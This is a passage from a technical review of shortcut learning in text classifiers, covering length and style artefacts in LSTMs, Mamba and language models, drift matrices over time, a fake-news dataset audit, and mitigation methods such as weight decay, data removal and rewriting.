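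*Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (You, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives direct evidence that Mamba learns shortcuts of another kind. A model with 130 million parameters read pairs of symbols and then had to give the partner of one of them. In training, the pairs always came at the start of the input. The model answered 99.7% of questions correctly when the pairs stayed there, but only 15.4% when they came at the end and 22.4% when they were scattered. A model trained on scattered pairs scored between 78% and 91% on all three arrangements. The first model had learned to rely on the position of the pairs, which worked only while that position stayed the same.

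This concerns position in retrieval, not length in classification. No published study appears to have tested whether text classifiers built on Mamba, xLSTM or RWKV depend on length. These classifiers can probably represent length well enough to use it, and doing so would reduce their training error as much as it reduces an LSTM's, so a developer should expect them to depend on it until a reverse test shows otherwise.

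### Language models used as classifiers

A developer can also classify texts with a large language model, either by *fine-tuning* it (training it further on labelled examples) or by putting a few labelled examples in the prompt. The second method, *in-context learning*, does not change the model's parameters, so it might avoid shortcuts that arise in training.

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, found that it does not. They tested five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters on seven datasets with two classes each. As examples, the prompt contained the eight longest texts of one class and the eight shortest of the other. In PAWS-X, a set of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases, these averaged about 84 and 28 words, including the fixed wording of the prompt. They then divided the test examples into six groups by length and measured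 accuracy for each class in each group.

In the results Schoch and Ji highlight, accuracy on a class fell when its test examples differed in length from the examples of that class in the prompt. The effect generally appeared with about eight examples and grew stronger with more. On one dataset, an average difference of two or three words between the classes was enough to produce it. Models fine-tuned on 200 examples chosen in the same way also learned to use length. Schoch and Ji also compared four sizes of the same model, from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and found that larger ones were not consistently more or less biased.

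Each of these results is an average of four trials, so they are somewhat more reliable than the single runs with RoBERTa. But the examples came from the extremes of each dataset, and the models are small by current standards. Schoch and Ji believe that their findings extend to larger models but lacked the computing power to check. There seems to be no published equivalent of the gap and reverse tests for the leading models of 2026.

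*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) offers some indirect evidence about a larger model, OLMo 3.1 32B. The study trained a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors to separate specious claims about research methods from plausible ones. The specious claims were systematically shorter. When trained on one subject area and tested on another, the classifier ranked a random specious claim above a random plausible one with probability 0.92, where guessing would give 0.5. After the researchers removed the direction in the vectors that tracked length, the probability fell to 0.79. Most of the classifier's ability therefore did not depend on length, though length had probably helped. Part of the drop might be due to losing other information that lay in the same direction.

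Language models can also favour long texts without any examples to learn from, which matters when people use them to grade documents. *MMReview* (2025) found that language models acting as peer reviewers tended to give longer papers higher scores, which did not match human reviewers' judgements. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), GPT-4o's empathy ratings rose by about 0.67 points for every 100 extra words. The size of the effect varies between comparisons. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a language model preferred one medical model's answers to its predecessor's 75.3% of the time, but only 59.5% when the answers were similar in length. For a different pair of models, the same restriction lowered the figure only from 58.8% to 56.9%.

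This bias comes from the model's earlier training, not from the developer's labelled texts as the LSTM's length rule did. Balancing the lengths of those texts would not remove it, and an overlap calculation would not reveal it. If people started to write longer documents, such a grader might raise its scores, much as the fixed cut-off assigned more texts to the long class under common growth.

### What a change of architecture would alter

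Training rewards any reduction in error, so if length helps predict the labels in the data, training favours using it. This applies to a Transformer with access to length as well as to a recurrent network. Recurrence determines how a network stores length, by updating a state at every token, but not whether using length reduces error.

The architecture still affects how a classifier handles text lengths that were absent from its training data. An LSTM's counter can keep rising beyond those lengths. RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens and discards the rest, so texts of 600 and 6,000 tokens both become inputs of 512. This could even hide the difference in file length that prompted the research. If notes average 40 tokens, a benign file of 50 notes has about 2,000 tokens and a catastrophic file of 300 has about 12,000. RoBERTa would cut both to 512, which removes the difference in length.

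It would also lose most of the content of both files. To use all the notes, a developer could apply RoBERTa to each one separately and add a second network to combine the results, but the number of notes could then become a shortcut again. Baillargeon and Lamontagne expect such layered models to have the same problem, but they left testing this to future work.

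## Measuring the effect in text collected over time

Researchers train a classifier on earlier texts and score it on later ones. Unlike a reverse test, which uses a change that researchers designed, this shows how the classifier responds to changes that really happened, although several usually happen at once.

### Drift matrices and forgetting curves

Holzinger and Colletti arrange such scores in a *drift matrix*. They divide the texts into K consecutive periods and train K models, the first on period 1, the second on periods 1 and 2, and so on. This imitates a developer who regularly retrains on everything collected so far. They then test every model on every period. The entry M_ij is the score on period j of the model trained on periods 1 to i. They hold back 30% of each period for testing, so they never test a model on its own training texts.

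Here is an invented example with three years and accuracy as the score:

| Trained up to | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| 2022 | 91% | 91% | 87% |
| 2023 | 91% | 92% | 92% |

The diagonal holds each model's score on the last period it trained on, and these scores average 91%. The cells to the right of the diagonal, where j is later than i, hold scores on periods the model had not yet seen. Their average, the *future score*, is 84.3%. The *decay* is the difference between the two averages, 6.7 points. For error measures, where lower is better, Holzinger and Colletti reverse the subtraction so that a positive decay always means worse performance.

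The *forgetting curve* gives the average score for each time gap ℓ between training and testing:

F(ℓ) = mean over i of M_{i, i+ℓ}

In the example it starts at 91%, falls to 86.5% after one year and reaches 80% after two. The name is slightly misleading, because the model's weights do not change, so it forgets nothing. In research on continual learning, "forgetting" usually means that a model gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) measures this kind of forgetting with a matrix of the same form, but compares scores on earlier stages before and after later updates.

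Decay can appear without any drift. In the example, the 2021 model had the least training data, and it accounts for two of the three future cells but only one of the three diagonal cells, so the future score would be lower than the diagonal average if accuracy just improved with more data. Later texts may also be harder for any model to classify. Comparing the cells in one column removes this second problem because the texts are the same. On the 2023 texts, the oldest model scores 80% and the newest 92%, although part of that gap may come from the newest model's larger training set.

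### Recurrent networks on reviews and abstracts

Holzinger and Colletti built drift matrices for two collections of text. The first contains 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, divided into half-years, and the models had to predict each review's star rating. The second contains titles and abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers, divided by year from 2000 to 2025, and the models had to assign each paper to one of seven subject categories.

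Most of the models took their token vectors from the same copy of RoBERTa, whose weights stayed fixed, and differed only in how they processed them. The simplest averaged the vectors. Others used convolution to pick out short word sequences, a GRU or LSTM that read the text in both directions, or a small Transformer. The study also included other pretrained models, such as DeBERTa-v3, with only a light final layer trained on the task. Every score is an average over three runs.

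For the reviews, the score is the squared error in stars, averaged within each rating and then across ratings so that the many five-star reviews do not dominate. For the abstracts, it is the probability that a random paper from a category ranks above a random paper from outside it, averaged over the seven categories. The table shows all three recurrent networks and some of the others. The same-period scores are calculated from the published future scores and decay.

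| Model | Amazon error, same period | Amazon error, future | Decay | arXiv score, same period | arXiv score, future | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.681 | 0.797 | 0.116 | 97.9% | 94.7% | 3.2 |
| LSTM | 0.696 | 0.824 | 0.128 | 98.1% | 95.2% | 2.9 |
| Two-layer LSTM with attention | 0.713 | 0.819 | 0.106 | 98.0% | 95.1% | 2.9 |
| Small Transformer | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.090 | 98.0% | 95.1% | 2.9 |
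| Small convolutional network | 0.746 | 0.860 | 0.114 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 3.4 |
| Small averaging network | 0.766 | 0.841 | 0.075 | 97.3% | 93.9% | 3.4 |
| DeBERTa-v3, fixed | 0.806 | 0.849 | 0.043 | 92.6% | 86.1% | 6.5 |

On the Amazon reviews, the recurrent networks decayed more than any other family, but their typical error rose only modestly, from about 0.83 to 0.90 stars. They still had the second, fourth and fifth lowest errors on future data among the 19 models tested. A developer who avoided them because of their decay would usually have chosen a less accurate model.

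On the abstracts, the recurrent networks' scores fell about as much as those of the other trained models, and much of that drop may be unrelated to the age of the training data. The LSTM trained up to 2016 scored 98.8% on papers from that year and 96.6% on later ones. The LSTM trained up to 2024 scored only 96.5% on papers from 2024, so recent papers seem to be harder to classify even for an up-to-date model. The fixed RoBERTa vectors may also hide some drift, because RoBERTa dates from 2019 and a model "trained up to 2008" therefore uses vectors that already reflect later writing.

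### Do the most useful features age fastest?

Holzinger and Colletti attribute their results to the features each kind of model can extract. They argue that a model that fits its training period closely uses features that separate the classes well in that period but are the first to stop doing so later. If they are right, reliance on length would be one case of a general rule.

Their Amazon results support this only weakly. Across the 19 models, a lower same-period error goes with a larger decay (a correlation of about −0.5). Without the three recurrent networks, the correlation is about −0.3, which could easily be chance with 16 models. The GRU and the small Transformer fitted their own periods almost equally well, yet the GRU decayed by 0.116 and the Transformer by 0.090. The abstracts show the opposite pattern. DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA had the lowest same-period scores and the largest decay,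 6.5 and 7.3 points, although DeBERTa-v3 was the most stable model on the reviews.

Holzinger and Colletti also report that the ranking on the reviews inverts far enough into the future, so that the models with the closest fit end up among the least accurate. The results for particular training cutoffs suggest another reading. Each cell gives the error on the last training period, then the average error on all later periods:

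| Trained up to the first half of | Recurrent | Transformer | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.859 → 1.101 | 0.794 → 0.967 | 0.876 → 0.993 |
| 2017 | 0.660 → 0.794 | 0.683 → 0.784 | 0.730 → 0.817 |
| 2020 | 0.629 → 0.723 | 0.668 → 0.748 | 0.729 → 0.802 |
| 2023 | 0.651 → 0.710 | 0.665 → 0.721 | 0.733 → 0.789 |

At these cutoffs, the recurrent networks fall behind the averaging networks only when they have trained on a single half-year of reviews, and they do not fit that half-year especially well either. The longest gaps between training and testing in a forgetting curve necessarily come from the earliest models, so the recurrent networks may fall behind more because they lack training data than because their features are old.

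The early models also inflate the overall decay. Even if there were no drift and every model kept its same-period error, averaging over the matrix would give the recurrent networks a decay of roughly 0.03, judging by the four cutoffs in the table. This is about a quarter of their actual average of 0.117.

Only a third collection, a century of school portraits, provides direct evidence about which features age. Holzinger and Colletti mapped the parts of each portrait that most influenced the prediction and found that, for convolutional networks, these parts came to be concentrated around the eyes. They report no equivalent mapping for text, and they call their analysis descriptive. They also did not match the models for size, which ranged from 83,000 to 2.2 million trained parameters on the text tasks.

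Text lengths were not reported. If the recurrent networks had relied on length and reviews had become longer or shorter, the networks' performance would have declined more than that of the other classifiers, which is what happened. But a change in phrasing could have had the same effect. Scoring the aligned and non-aligned texts separately in every cell of the matrix would help to distinguish the two explanations.

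### Simulated drift in text streams

Researchers who simulate drift know exactly what changed and when. Garcia and colleagues' four drift generators swap opposite labels (class swap), move every label to the next class (class shift), replace adjectives with their antonyms (adjective swap) or skip three randomly chosen years (time-slice removal).

The team used ten samples of the Yelp reviews and ten of the Airbnb reviews, and turned each review into a vector with a pretrained Transformer. The table shows accuracy over the whole stream for the best and the worst of the continually learning classifiers. The best was a support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary between the classes, and the worst was naive Bayes, which models how the vectors in each class are distributed.

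| Drift | Yelp, SVM | Yelp, naive Bayes | Airbnb, SVM | Airbnb, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 58.2% | 46.5% | 97.2% | 84.7% |
| Class swap, once | 58.1% | 38.4% | 97.2% | 53.9% |
| Class shift, three times | 57.6% | 27.1% | 97.1% | 49.0% |
| Time-slice removal | 58.0% | 46.4% | 97.2% | 84.4% |
| Adjective swap, once | 55.0% | 39.8% | 96.6% | 79.1% |
| Adjective swap, three times | 55.6% | 41.5% | 96.7% | 80.0% |

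The SVM relearned the exchanged labels so quickly that its overall accuracy barely changed, while naive Bayes recovered slowly. A third classifier, an adaptive random forest, shows the value of noticing the change. After three class shifts on Yelp, it scored 41.6% without a drift detector and 54.5% with one. (The Airbnb labels came from a pretrained sentiment model, so those scores measure agreement with that model and not with the guests.)

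Swapping adjectives for their antonyms did more lasting harm to the SVM than exchanging all the labels. Only adjectives with a known antonym change, so a review may contain "bad prices" next to an enthusiastic verb. This mix probably makes the review harder to classify, even for a model that has fully adapted. When Garcia and colleagues swapped adjectives three times, scores fell after the first and third swaps but rose after the second. They suggest that the classifiers had not completely forgotten the earlier pattern.

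None of these methods isolates an artefact, and adjective swap is roughly the opposite of a reverse test. It replaces one word with another, so text length stays about the same, and a classifier that used only length would perform almost as well as before.

Time-slice removal is the most natural of the four methods because it leaves the reviews as people wrote them and keeps any real change in length over the missing years. All the classifiers performed steadily on these streams. Either the writing had changed little or the classifiers adapted as they went, but the team did not measure which.

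The Airbnb stream also contained a drift that nobody had added. Scores fell around the 80,000th review in every version except the one with missing years, and the cause is unknown. In their review of the field, Garcia and colleagues found only one collection of real texts with labelled drifts, which tracks how sentiment changed during a soccer match.

### A shortcut that survives a chronological test

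Splitting a collection by date, a common way to make a test more realistic, can miss a strong shortcut completely. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) shows this in an audit of a popular fake-news collection, which contains 21,417 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers routinely score about 99% on it, although judging whether a story is true normally requires evidence from outside the text.

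Verma scored the classifiers mainly by F1, which combines precision (the share of articles flagged as fake that really are) with recall (the share of fakes that the classifier catches). A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. The audit found three obvious leaks:

- The subject field takes entirely different values for real and fake articles, so a classifier that sees only this field and no text has an F1 of 1.000.
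- The name "Reuters" occurs in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.
- Without removal of duplicates, 19.4% of the test articles also occur word for word in the training set.

Removing the agency name and the duplicates lowered the F1 of a simple text classifier only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The remaining clues were spread throughout the articles' style. Real articles contained "said" and the names of weekdays, while fake ones contained "video" and "featured image". Deleting the 1,000 most influential words still left an F1 of 0.926, and 543 training articles were enough to reach 0.933. Verma concludes that classifiers on this corpus recognise publishers' house style and topics rather than whether an article is true.

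Length probably contributes little here. The real articles average 396 words and the fake ones 437, and Verma's simple classifiers remove most of this difference by scaling every text's vector to the same size. But house style is an artefact in the same sense as length.

Verma then tested classifiers on random, chronological and topic-disjoint splits of the cleaned corpus. The chronological split used the latest 20% of the articles as the test set. The topic-disjoint split put different subject values in the training and test sets, such as US politics and world news for the real articles. The table compares the best simple classifier, a linear model based on words and word pairs, with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. *Average precision* measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones. It is the average of the precision at each fake article in the ranked list, and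 a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Split | Fake share of test set | Linear model, average precision | Linear model, F1 | DistilBERT, average precision | DistilBERT, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.1% | 0.9995 | 0.9905 | 1.0000 | 0.9993 |
| Chronological | 11.3% | 0.9964 | 0.9774 | 0.9999 | 0.9922 |
| Topic-disjoint | 11.9% | 0.9475 | 0.8067 | 0.8711 | 0.2592 |

The chronological split hardly affected either model. The topic-disjoint split lowered average precision by 5.2 points for the linear model and 12.9 points for DistilBERT, although DistilBERT outperformed the linear model on the other two splits.

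### Separating label shift from lost discrimination

The fall in F1 from 0.9905 to 0.8067 has two sources, because fakes make up 46.1% of the random test set but only 11.9% of the topic-disjoint one. Let π be the share of fakes, R the recall and f the false-alarm rate, which is the share of real articles flagged as fake. Then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f)

If fakes become rarer (a label shift), π falls and so does precision, even if the classifier treats each kind of article as before. If R falls or f rises, the classifier has become worse at telling the two kinds apart at its current threshold.

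*Prior-matched scoring* removes the first effect. Verma kept all of the roughly 1,300 fakes in the topic-disjoint test set and drew about 1,500 real articles at random, so that fakes again made up 46.1% of the articles. The prior-matched F1, averaged over 20 such draws, was 0.9427 for the linear model and 0.6886 for DistilBERT. On the chronological split, the linear model's prior-matched F1 was 0.9914, slightly above its score on the random split, so its small loss on the chronological split came entirely from the rarity of fakes.

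The formula reproduces these results. The linear model's recall and precision on the topic-disjoint set imply a false-alarm rate of about 5.5%, compared with 0.6% on the random split. With π set back to 46.1%, the formula gives an F1 of 0.943, almost exactly the value obtained by resampling.

Verma attributes most of the fall in F1 to the changed class balance and a decision threshold that no longer suits it. But neither the class balance nor the error rates alone account for most of the fall, and how much is attributed to each depends on which change is applied first. If only the share of fakes had changed, F1 would have fallen from 0.9905 to about 0.973. If only the error rates had changed, it would have fallen to 0.943. Together the two changes reduce it to 0.807, because false alarms lower precision far more when fakes are rare.

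Average precision also depends on class balance, although Verma treats it as unaffected, because a random ranking scores about the share of fakes. The chronological and topic-disjoint sets have nearly the same share, which makes them the fairer comparison, and there the linear model's average precision still falls from 0.9964 to 0.9475. The probability that a random fake ranks above a random real article, which does not depend on class balance, also falls from 0.9993 to 0.9872, so the model has lost some ability to tell the classes apart.

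DistilBERT lost much more. It flagged about 77% of the real articles in the topic-disjoint test as fake. Over five training runs, its average precision had a mean of 0.861 and a standard deviation of 0.057, and even the best run scored below the linear model. Nothing in development would have revealed this, since the same DistilBERT model had an F1 of 0.9995 on validation articles from the training topics.

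A final test used LIAR, a separate collection of political statements rated by fact-checkers. None of the models trained on the news corpus reached 56% accuracy, the score from labelling every statement true. The statements average only 18 words, so this failure reflects a change in format as well as source.

### When time order is an informative test

According to Verma, the chronological split did no harm because house style stayed the same over the roughly two years the test covered. The same agency wrote the real articles before and after the dividing date, and the shortcut kept working.

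A classifier can depend completely on an artefact, such as text length, and still keep its score as long as the share of aligned texts stays the same. Testing on later texts therefore exposes a shortcut only if the artefact changed during the period tested. For example, an insurer might train a classifier on claims from 2019 to 2021 and find that it works just as well on claims from 2022. If the rules for writing notes were the same in all four years, the insurer can learn almost nothing from this result about whether the classifier relies on file size.

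A topic-disjoint split forces a change instead of waiting for one, but it does not isolate a single cause. Subject values in this corpus are associated with topic, section of the publication and time of collection, so Verma cannot tell which of them caused the loss. A developer who suspects a particular artefact will learn more from a chronological test after checking whether that artefact changed between the two periods.

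### Writing with language models as a source of drift

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, language models have changed the way people write many kinds of text, including some that organisations commonly classify. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of text from 2022 to 2024 that was written with the help of these models. By late 2024, the estimated share was about 18% in consumers' complaints about financial services, up to 24% in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases.

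There is less evidence on length, and it is mixed. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) examined peer reviews of papers submitted to two AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. Reviews that showed signs of language model use were longer than the others. That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the study looked for model use only in reviews containing at least one word from a list of words typical of language models, and a long review is more likely to contain one. Average review length at ICLR rose and fell before rising again.

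The same study gives a real example of lengths converging between classes. Reviewers rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and confident reviewers have tended to write longer reports. In recent years their reports have become shorter, while those of the least confident reviewers have become longer since 2023. A classifier that had learned to infer confidence from length would now have a weaker signal. The study suggests that language models help unsure reviewers write more, but it did not test this.

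Style has changed more clearly than length. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared 3,000 human-written passages with versions that language models had improved. The improved versions used longer and more complex words and a less varied vocabulary. In more than 37,000 papers on language processing from 2020 to 2024, Miletić and Falk also found significant changes in how often authors used particular words and in what contexts. *PRAIB* (2026) found that reviewers' reports became harder to read after ChatGPT appeared, with longer sentences and more complex vocabulary. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* found a slight decline in the sophistication of reviewers' vocabulary, but it measured vocabulary differently, by how common the words and phrases are in academic writing.

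A classifier is most likely to rely on style when style correlates with the class. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that 21% of the peer reviews at a leading AI conference were AI-generated, and that these reviews gave scores a full point higher on average. A model trained to predict scores from such reviews could learn to recognise machine-written prose, and would then fail if reviewers changed their tools or habits. The paper also found that language models alter an essay's meaning even when asked only to correct its grammar, so this kind of drift can affect content as well as style.

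An artefact can even come to predict the opposite label. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, scored research manuscripts for complexity, based on the length of sentences and words. More complex manuscripts were more likely to appear in a journal or conference if they showed no signs of language model use, but less likely to if they did. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 conference submissions.

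This is the closest real-world counterpart to the reversed lengths in the Amazon experiment, but it compares two groups of manuscripts from the same years rather than one population before and after a change. The method for detecting language-model use was also imperfect and relied on abstracts. Still, as the share of manuscripts written with language-model assistance grows, a classifier that learned from older manuscripts to treat complex prose as a sign of quality will be wrong more often.

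The case with the most precise date comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people apply for short jobs. On April 19, 2023, it gave some of its users a tool that writes a cover letter to match the job description. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed 5.8 million applications from the months around that date. They measured how closely the words of each letter matched the job description and how often employers contacted the applicant. The correlation between the two fell by 52% after the launch, and the change was visible within the first month.

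The tool gave the most help to applicants who had previously tailored their letters least, so good and poor letters became more alike. Employers also seem to have stopped trusting well-matched letters. The correlation fell even for letters written without the tool, while the correlation with applicants' reputation scores rose by 22%. This second change is concept drift in the strict sense, because the same letter now led to a different outcome. A model trained to predict employers' responses from the letters would have needed new labels, however well it represented the text.

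Language models may also shift the class balance. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, studied more than 13 million reviews on the business review site Trustpilot. In the week after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices, reviews without proof of purchase became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. The effect was modest in percentage points, and new models accounted for more of it than price cuts did. Lerman and colleagues suspect that firms were attacking competitors. They did not measure review length, so their result shows label shift but not whether the reviews also read differently.

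Holzinger and Colletti's Amazon reviews end in September 2023, so their drift matrices contain little of this change. Their abstracts run to 2025, and the recurrent networks trained on data up to 2024 lost only 0.2 points on the following year. But sorting papers by subject depends mostly on topic, which probably stays the same when someone polishes an abstract with a language model. A task that depends on tone, effort or length would be a harder test, but there seems to be no published drift matrix covering these years for such a task.

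## Training methods that reduce the dependence

A developer who suspects that a classifier will rely on length can change how the network trains, which texts it trains on, or the training objective. Dropout and weight decay require no information about the artefact. The other methods use the texts' lengths or sources, and most of them require some training texts that go against the length pattern. Baillargeon and colleagues tested dropout and weight decay on LSTMs, but the evidence for the other methods comes mainly from Transformers.

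### Dropout

Dropout sets a random share of a network's inputs to zero during training, so the network can't depend on just a few of them. Baillargeon and colleagues applied 25% dropout to their random sequences with mean lengths of 10 and 100 tokens. The LSTM still classified every sequence correctly, and rates of 50% and 75% gave similar results.

Dropout sets values to zero but does not shorten a sequence, contrary to the suggestion that it changes the lengths of both classes in proportion and so leaves a difference. The LSTM still performs one update per token, and the biases in its gates and candidate cell state, which dropout on the inputs does not affect, are enough to drive a counter. Even deleting a quarter of the tokens would only reduce lengths of 10 and 100 to about 7.5 and 75.

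### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero throughout training. In the version that Baillargeon and colleagues describe, it adds a term to the gradient of the training loss L for each parameter θ:

gradient = ∂L/∂θ + λθ

A larger λ strengthens the pull. With λ at 0.1, the LSTM's accuracy on the random sequences fell from 100% to 50%, which is what a classifier should score on noise. In a plot of the final hidden states, the two classes overlapped again.

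Baillargeon and colleagues argue that random inputs contain no pattern in any dimension, so the network needs weights on every dimension to capture length. Weight decay favours a few small weights, so it would steer the network towards informative content. This explanation does not fit the way an LSTM can count, because a counter needs only one component of the memory cell, with small weights on the inputs and a large bias in the forget gate.

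That large bias suggests another explanation. Training settles where the gradient of the loss balances the weight decay. To hold a bias of 5 against a decay of 0.1, the loss must supply a gradient of 0.5. But σ is almost flat at 5, with a slope of only 0.007, so the loss gradient is usually small there. This flatness protects a counter from unusual tokens but does little to stop weight decay from steadily shrinking the bias. If the bias falls to 1, the forget gate falls to 0.73, and the memory loses more than a quarter of its value at every step. The count then levels off within about 15 tokens, so texts of 79 and 90 tokens give practically the same count.

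Baillargeon and colleagues did not examine the gates, so this remains a hypothesis, but related work helps explain why the decay had to be strong. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022), El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde trained one-unit LSTMs on bracket strings of up to 50 tokens. The networks handled nearly all strings of up to 100 tokens but failed on every string of 1,000, and the gates rarely reached the ends of their range. Counting over familiar lengths therefore does not require gates at exactly 1, and a mild decay that keeps them slightly below 1 would not prevent it. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) reports preliminary evidence that Transformers' weights keep growing under ordinary decay and stop only when the decay is unusually large. Grunenwald and colleagues used a decay of 0.0001 in all their training,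 and their film-plot classifier still relied heavily on length.

### An ambiguous control

A strong enough penalty can stop a network from learning anything, so a score of 50% on random data is a good result only if the network can still learn content. To check this, Baillargeon and colleagues added a marker, a vector of ones, to the random data. The LSTM with a decay of 0.1 scored 100% on the marked data, so they concluded that it had used the marker rather than length.

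Their description of the marked data is unclear. It says that they modified "10% of the positive class sequences" and that the marker should allow 100% accuracy. If only one positive sequence in ten contained the marker, content could not give 100%. The best rule would call marked sequences positive and all others negative, which is right for all the negatives but only a tenth of the positives:

½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55

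The other 45 points would have to come from length, which would mean that weight decay had failed. More likely, the team replaced about 10% of the vectors in each positive sequence. The marker alone could then separate the classes, which would be consistent with the 50% on unmarked noise.

Even on this reading, the control is incomplete because the two classes still had completely different lengths. The marker and the length therefore indicated the same class in every test sequence. Testing the marker in sequences of the other class's length would have shown which of the two the LSTM used.

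### Weight decay on Amazon reviews

The team then trained an LSTM on the altered Amazon reviews, in which length determines the class. After a thorough search they chose a decay of 0.045:

| Training | Original test | Gap test | Reverse test | Edited reverse test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered set, no decay | 53.2% | 100.0% | 7.0% | 90.4% |
| Altered set, decay of 0.045 | 76.6% | 89.6% | 63.9% | 82.3% |
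| Full set, no decay | 94.7% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 92.8% |

Accuracy on the reverse test rose by about two thirds of the gap between the earlier result and that of the LSTM trained on the full set. This is a large improvement, since the LSTM could fit the altered set without learning content. But editing the reverse reviews to restore the old length pattern raised accuracy from 63.9% to 82.3%, so the model still depended heavily on length.

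Weight decay also did some damage. Baillargeon and colleagues expected it to lower the gap score from 100% towards 95.1%, the score of an LSTM that relies on content, but the score fell to 89.6%. If weight decay makes the memory leak, the LSTM would also tend to lose information from early in a review.

According to the formula for mixtures of aligned and non-aligned reviews, the LSTM with weight decay becomes the better choice once more than about 15% of reviews go against the old pattern. However, a developer would have trouble finding the right decay setting. If the validation reviews followed the training pattern, the developer would choose no decay, because that gives 100% accuracy on them. Tuning the decay requires reviews that violate the pattern, and Baillargeon and colleagues do not mention which reviews they used.

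Baillargeon and Lamontagne report that the method later failed to eliminate the effect of length in their own work on insurance claims, the problem that had prompted the research. They give no figures and do not name the model, so it is unclear whether the network or the data caused the failure.

### Removing texts outside the shared length range

Baillargeon and Lamontagne preferred to change the data. They took the review sets with partial overlap, removed every review whose length occurred in only one class, and trained RoBERTa on the rest. They also tried rewriting reviews to change their lengths. All the accuracies in this table are for the original test sets:

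| Reviews and training overlap | Untreated | After removal | After rewriting | Overlap after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 80% | 87.7% | 95.4% | 90.4% | 84% |
| Amazon, 50% | 70.3% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 65% |
| Amazon, 25% | 60.0% | 94.7% | 69.2% | 46% |
| Amazon, 0% | 53.2% | impossible | 62.8% | 24% |
| Yelp, 80% | 94.4% | 98.1% | 86.6% | 89% |
| Yelp, 50% | 74.6% | 97.8% | 73.9% | 62% |
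| Yelp, 25% | 64.5% | 97.5% | 79.1% | 40% |
| Yelp, 0% | 56.0% | impossible | 69.0% | 15% |

Removing training examples whose lengths occur in only one class restored accuracy to the level reached with the full training sets. At 25% overlap on Amazon, RoBERTa was trained only on reviews of about 70 to 85 tokens and still classified 94.7% of reviews of all lengths correctly. Baillargeon and Lamontagne credit its pretraining, which makes a small part of the data sufficient. They did not test an LSTM trained from scratch, which lacks this advantage. At 0% overlap the classes share no lengths, so removal would leave nothing to train on.

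The artefact was created by cutting the ends off two nearly identical length distributions. Within the range that remained in both classes, the lengths still matched, so removal undid the manipulation almost exactly. Removal would therefore work less well on most real data than it did here.

When classes naturally differ in text length, they still differ within the range of lengths they share, so keeping only texts in that range does not remove the cue. For example, if two classes have mean lengths of 10 and 14 tokens, each with a standard deviation of 2, and lengths more than three standard deviations from a class's mean are ignored, the shared range is 8 to 16 tokens. Removing texts outside this range discards 16% of the data, but a cut-off at 12 tokens still classifies 81% of the remaining texts correctly, compared with 84% before the removal.

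A stricter method is to keep the same number of texts from each class at every length and discard the rest. Length alone then no longer helps predict the class. If the classes are equally large, the share of texts kept equals the length overlap, which is only 32% in this example. If one class is much rarer, it can lose a smaller share of its texts. An insurer with thousands of benign files and a few hundred catastrophic ones could keep most of the catastrophic files if it had enough long benign files to match them.

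Matching can also leave an unusual sample. Catastrophic claims with short files may be the ones that settled quickly, and benign claims with long files may involve a dispute. A network trained on this sample might do poorly on ordinary claims even if it no longer uses length.

### Rewriting texts to change their length

Baillargeon and Lamontagne's second method keeps the texts but brings the lengths of the two classes closer together. It uses RoBERTa's original training task, filling in missing words. They lengthened texts in the class of short reviews by inserting blanks at random, on average about 15 per 100 tokens, and shortened texts in the class of long reviews by replacing pairs of neighbouring words with single blanks. RoBERTa then filled the blanks with plausible words. Unlike removing texts, this works even if the classes share no lengths.

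On Amazon, the gains are about as large as the new overlaps would suggest. After untreated training, RoBERTa scored 70% at 50% overlap and 88% at 80%, and interpolating between these gives about 79% at 65%. The rewritten set with 65% overlap gave 77.2%. Rewriting therefore helps only to the extent that it makes the lengths more similar, and changing a text by 15% cannot close a gap as large as that between 50 and 300 notes.

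The Yelp results are harder to explain. Accuracy rose by 13 to 15 points at the two lowest overlaps but fell slightly at 50%, which the paper nonetheless counts as a case where rewriting helped. At 80%, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 86.6%, even though the overlap had risen. These are single runs, but a loss of nearly eight points is probably too large to be due to chance.

One possible cause is that rewriting introduced a new artefact. Only short-class reviews received extra words and only long-class reviews had words merged, so traces of each kind of edit indicated the class. RoBERTa could have learned to recognise these traces, which would be absent from the unedited test reviews. Applying both kinds of edit to both classes would avoid this.

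### Invariant risk minimization

A developer can exploit variation in the link between length and class instead of removing the link. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) divides the training data into *environments*, such as different sources or periods, in which the artefact has different strengths. It then looks for a single classifier that is as good as possible in every environment without adjustment. A classifier that relies on an unstable artefact does not meet this condition, because its confidence will be too low in some environments and too high in others.

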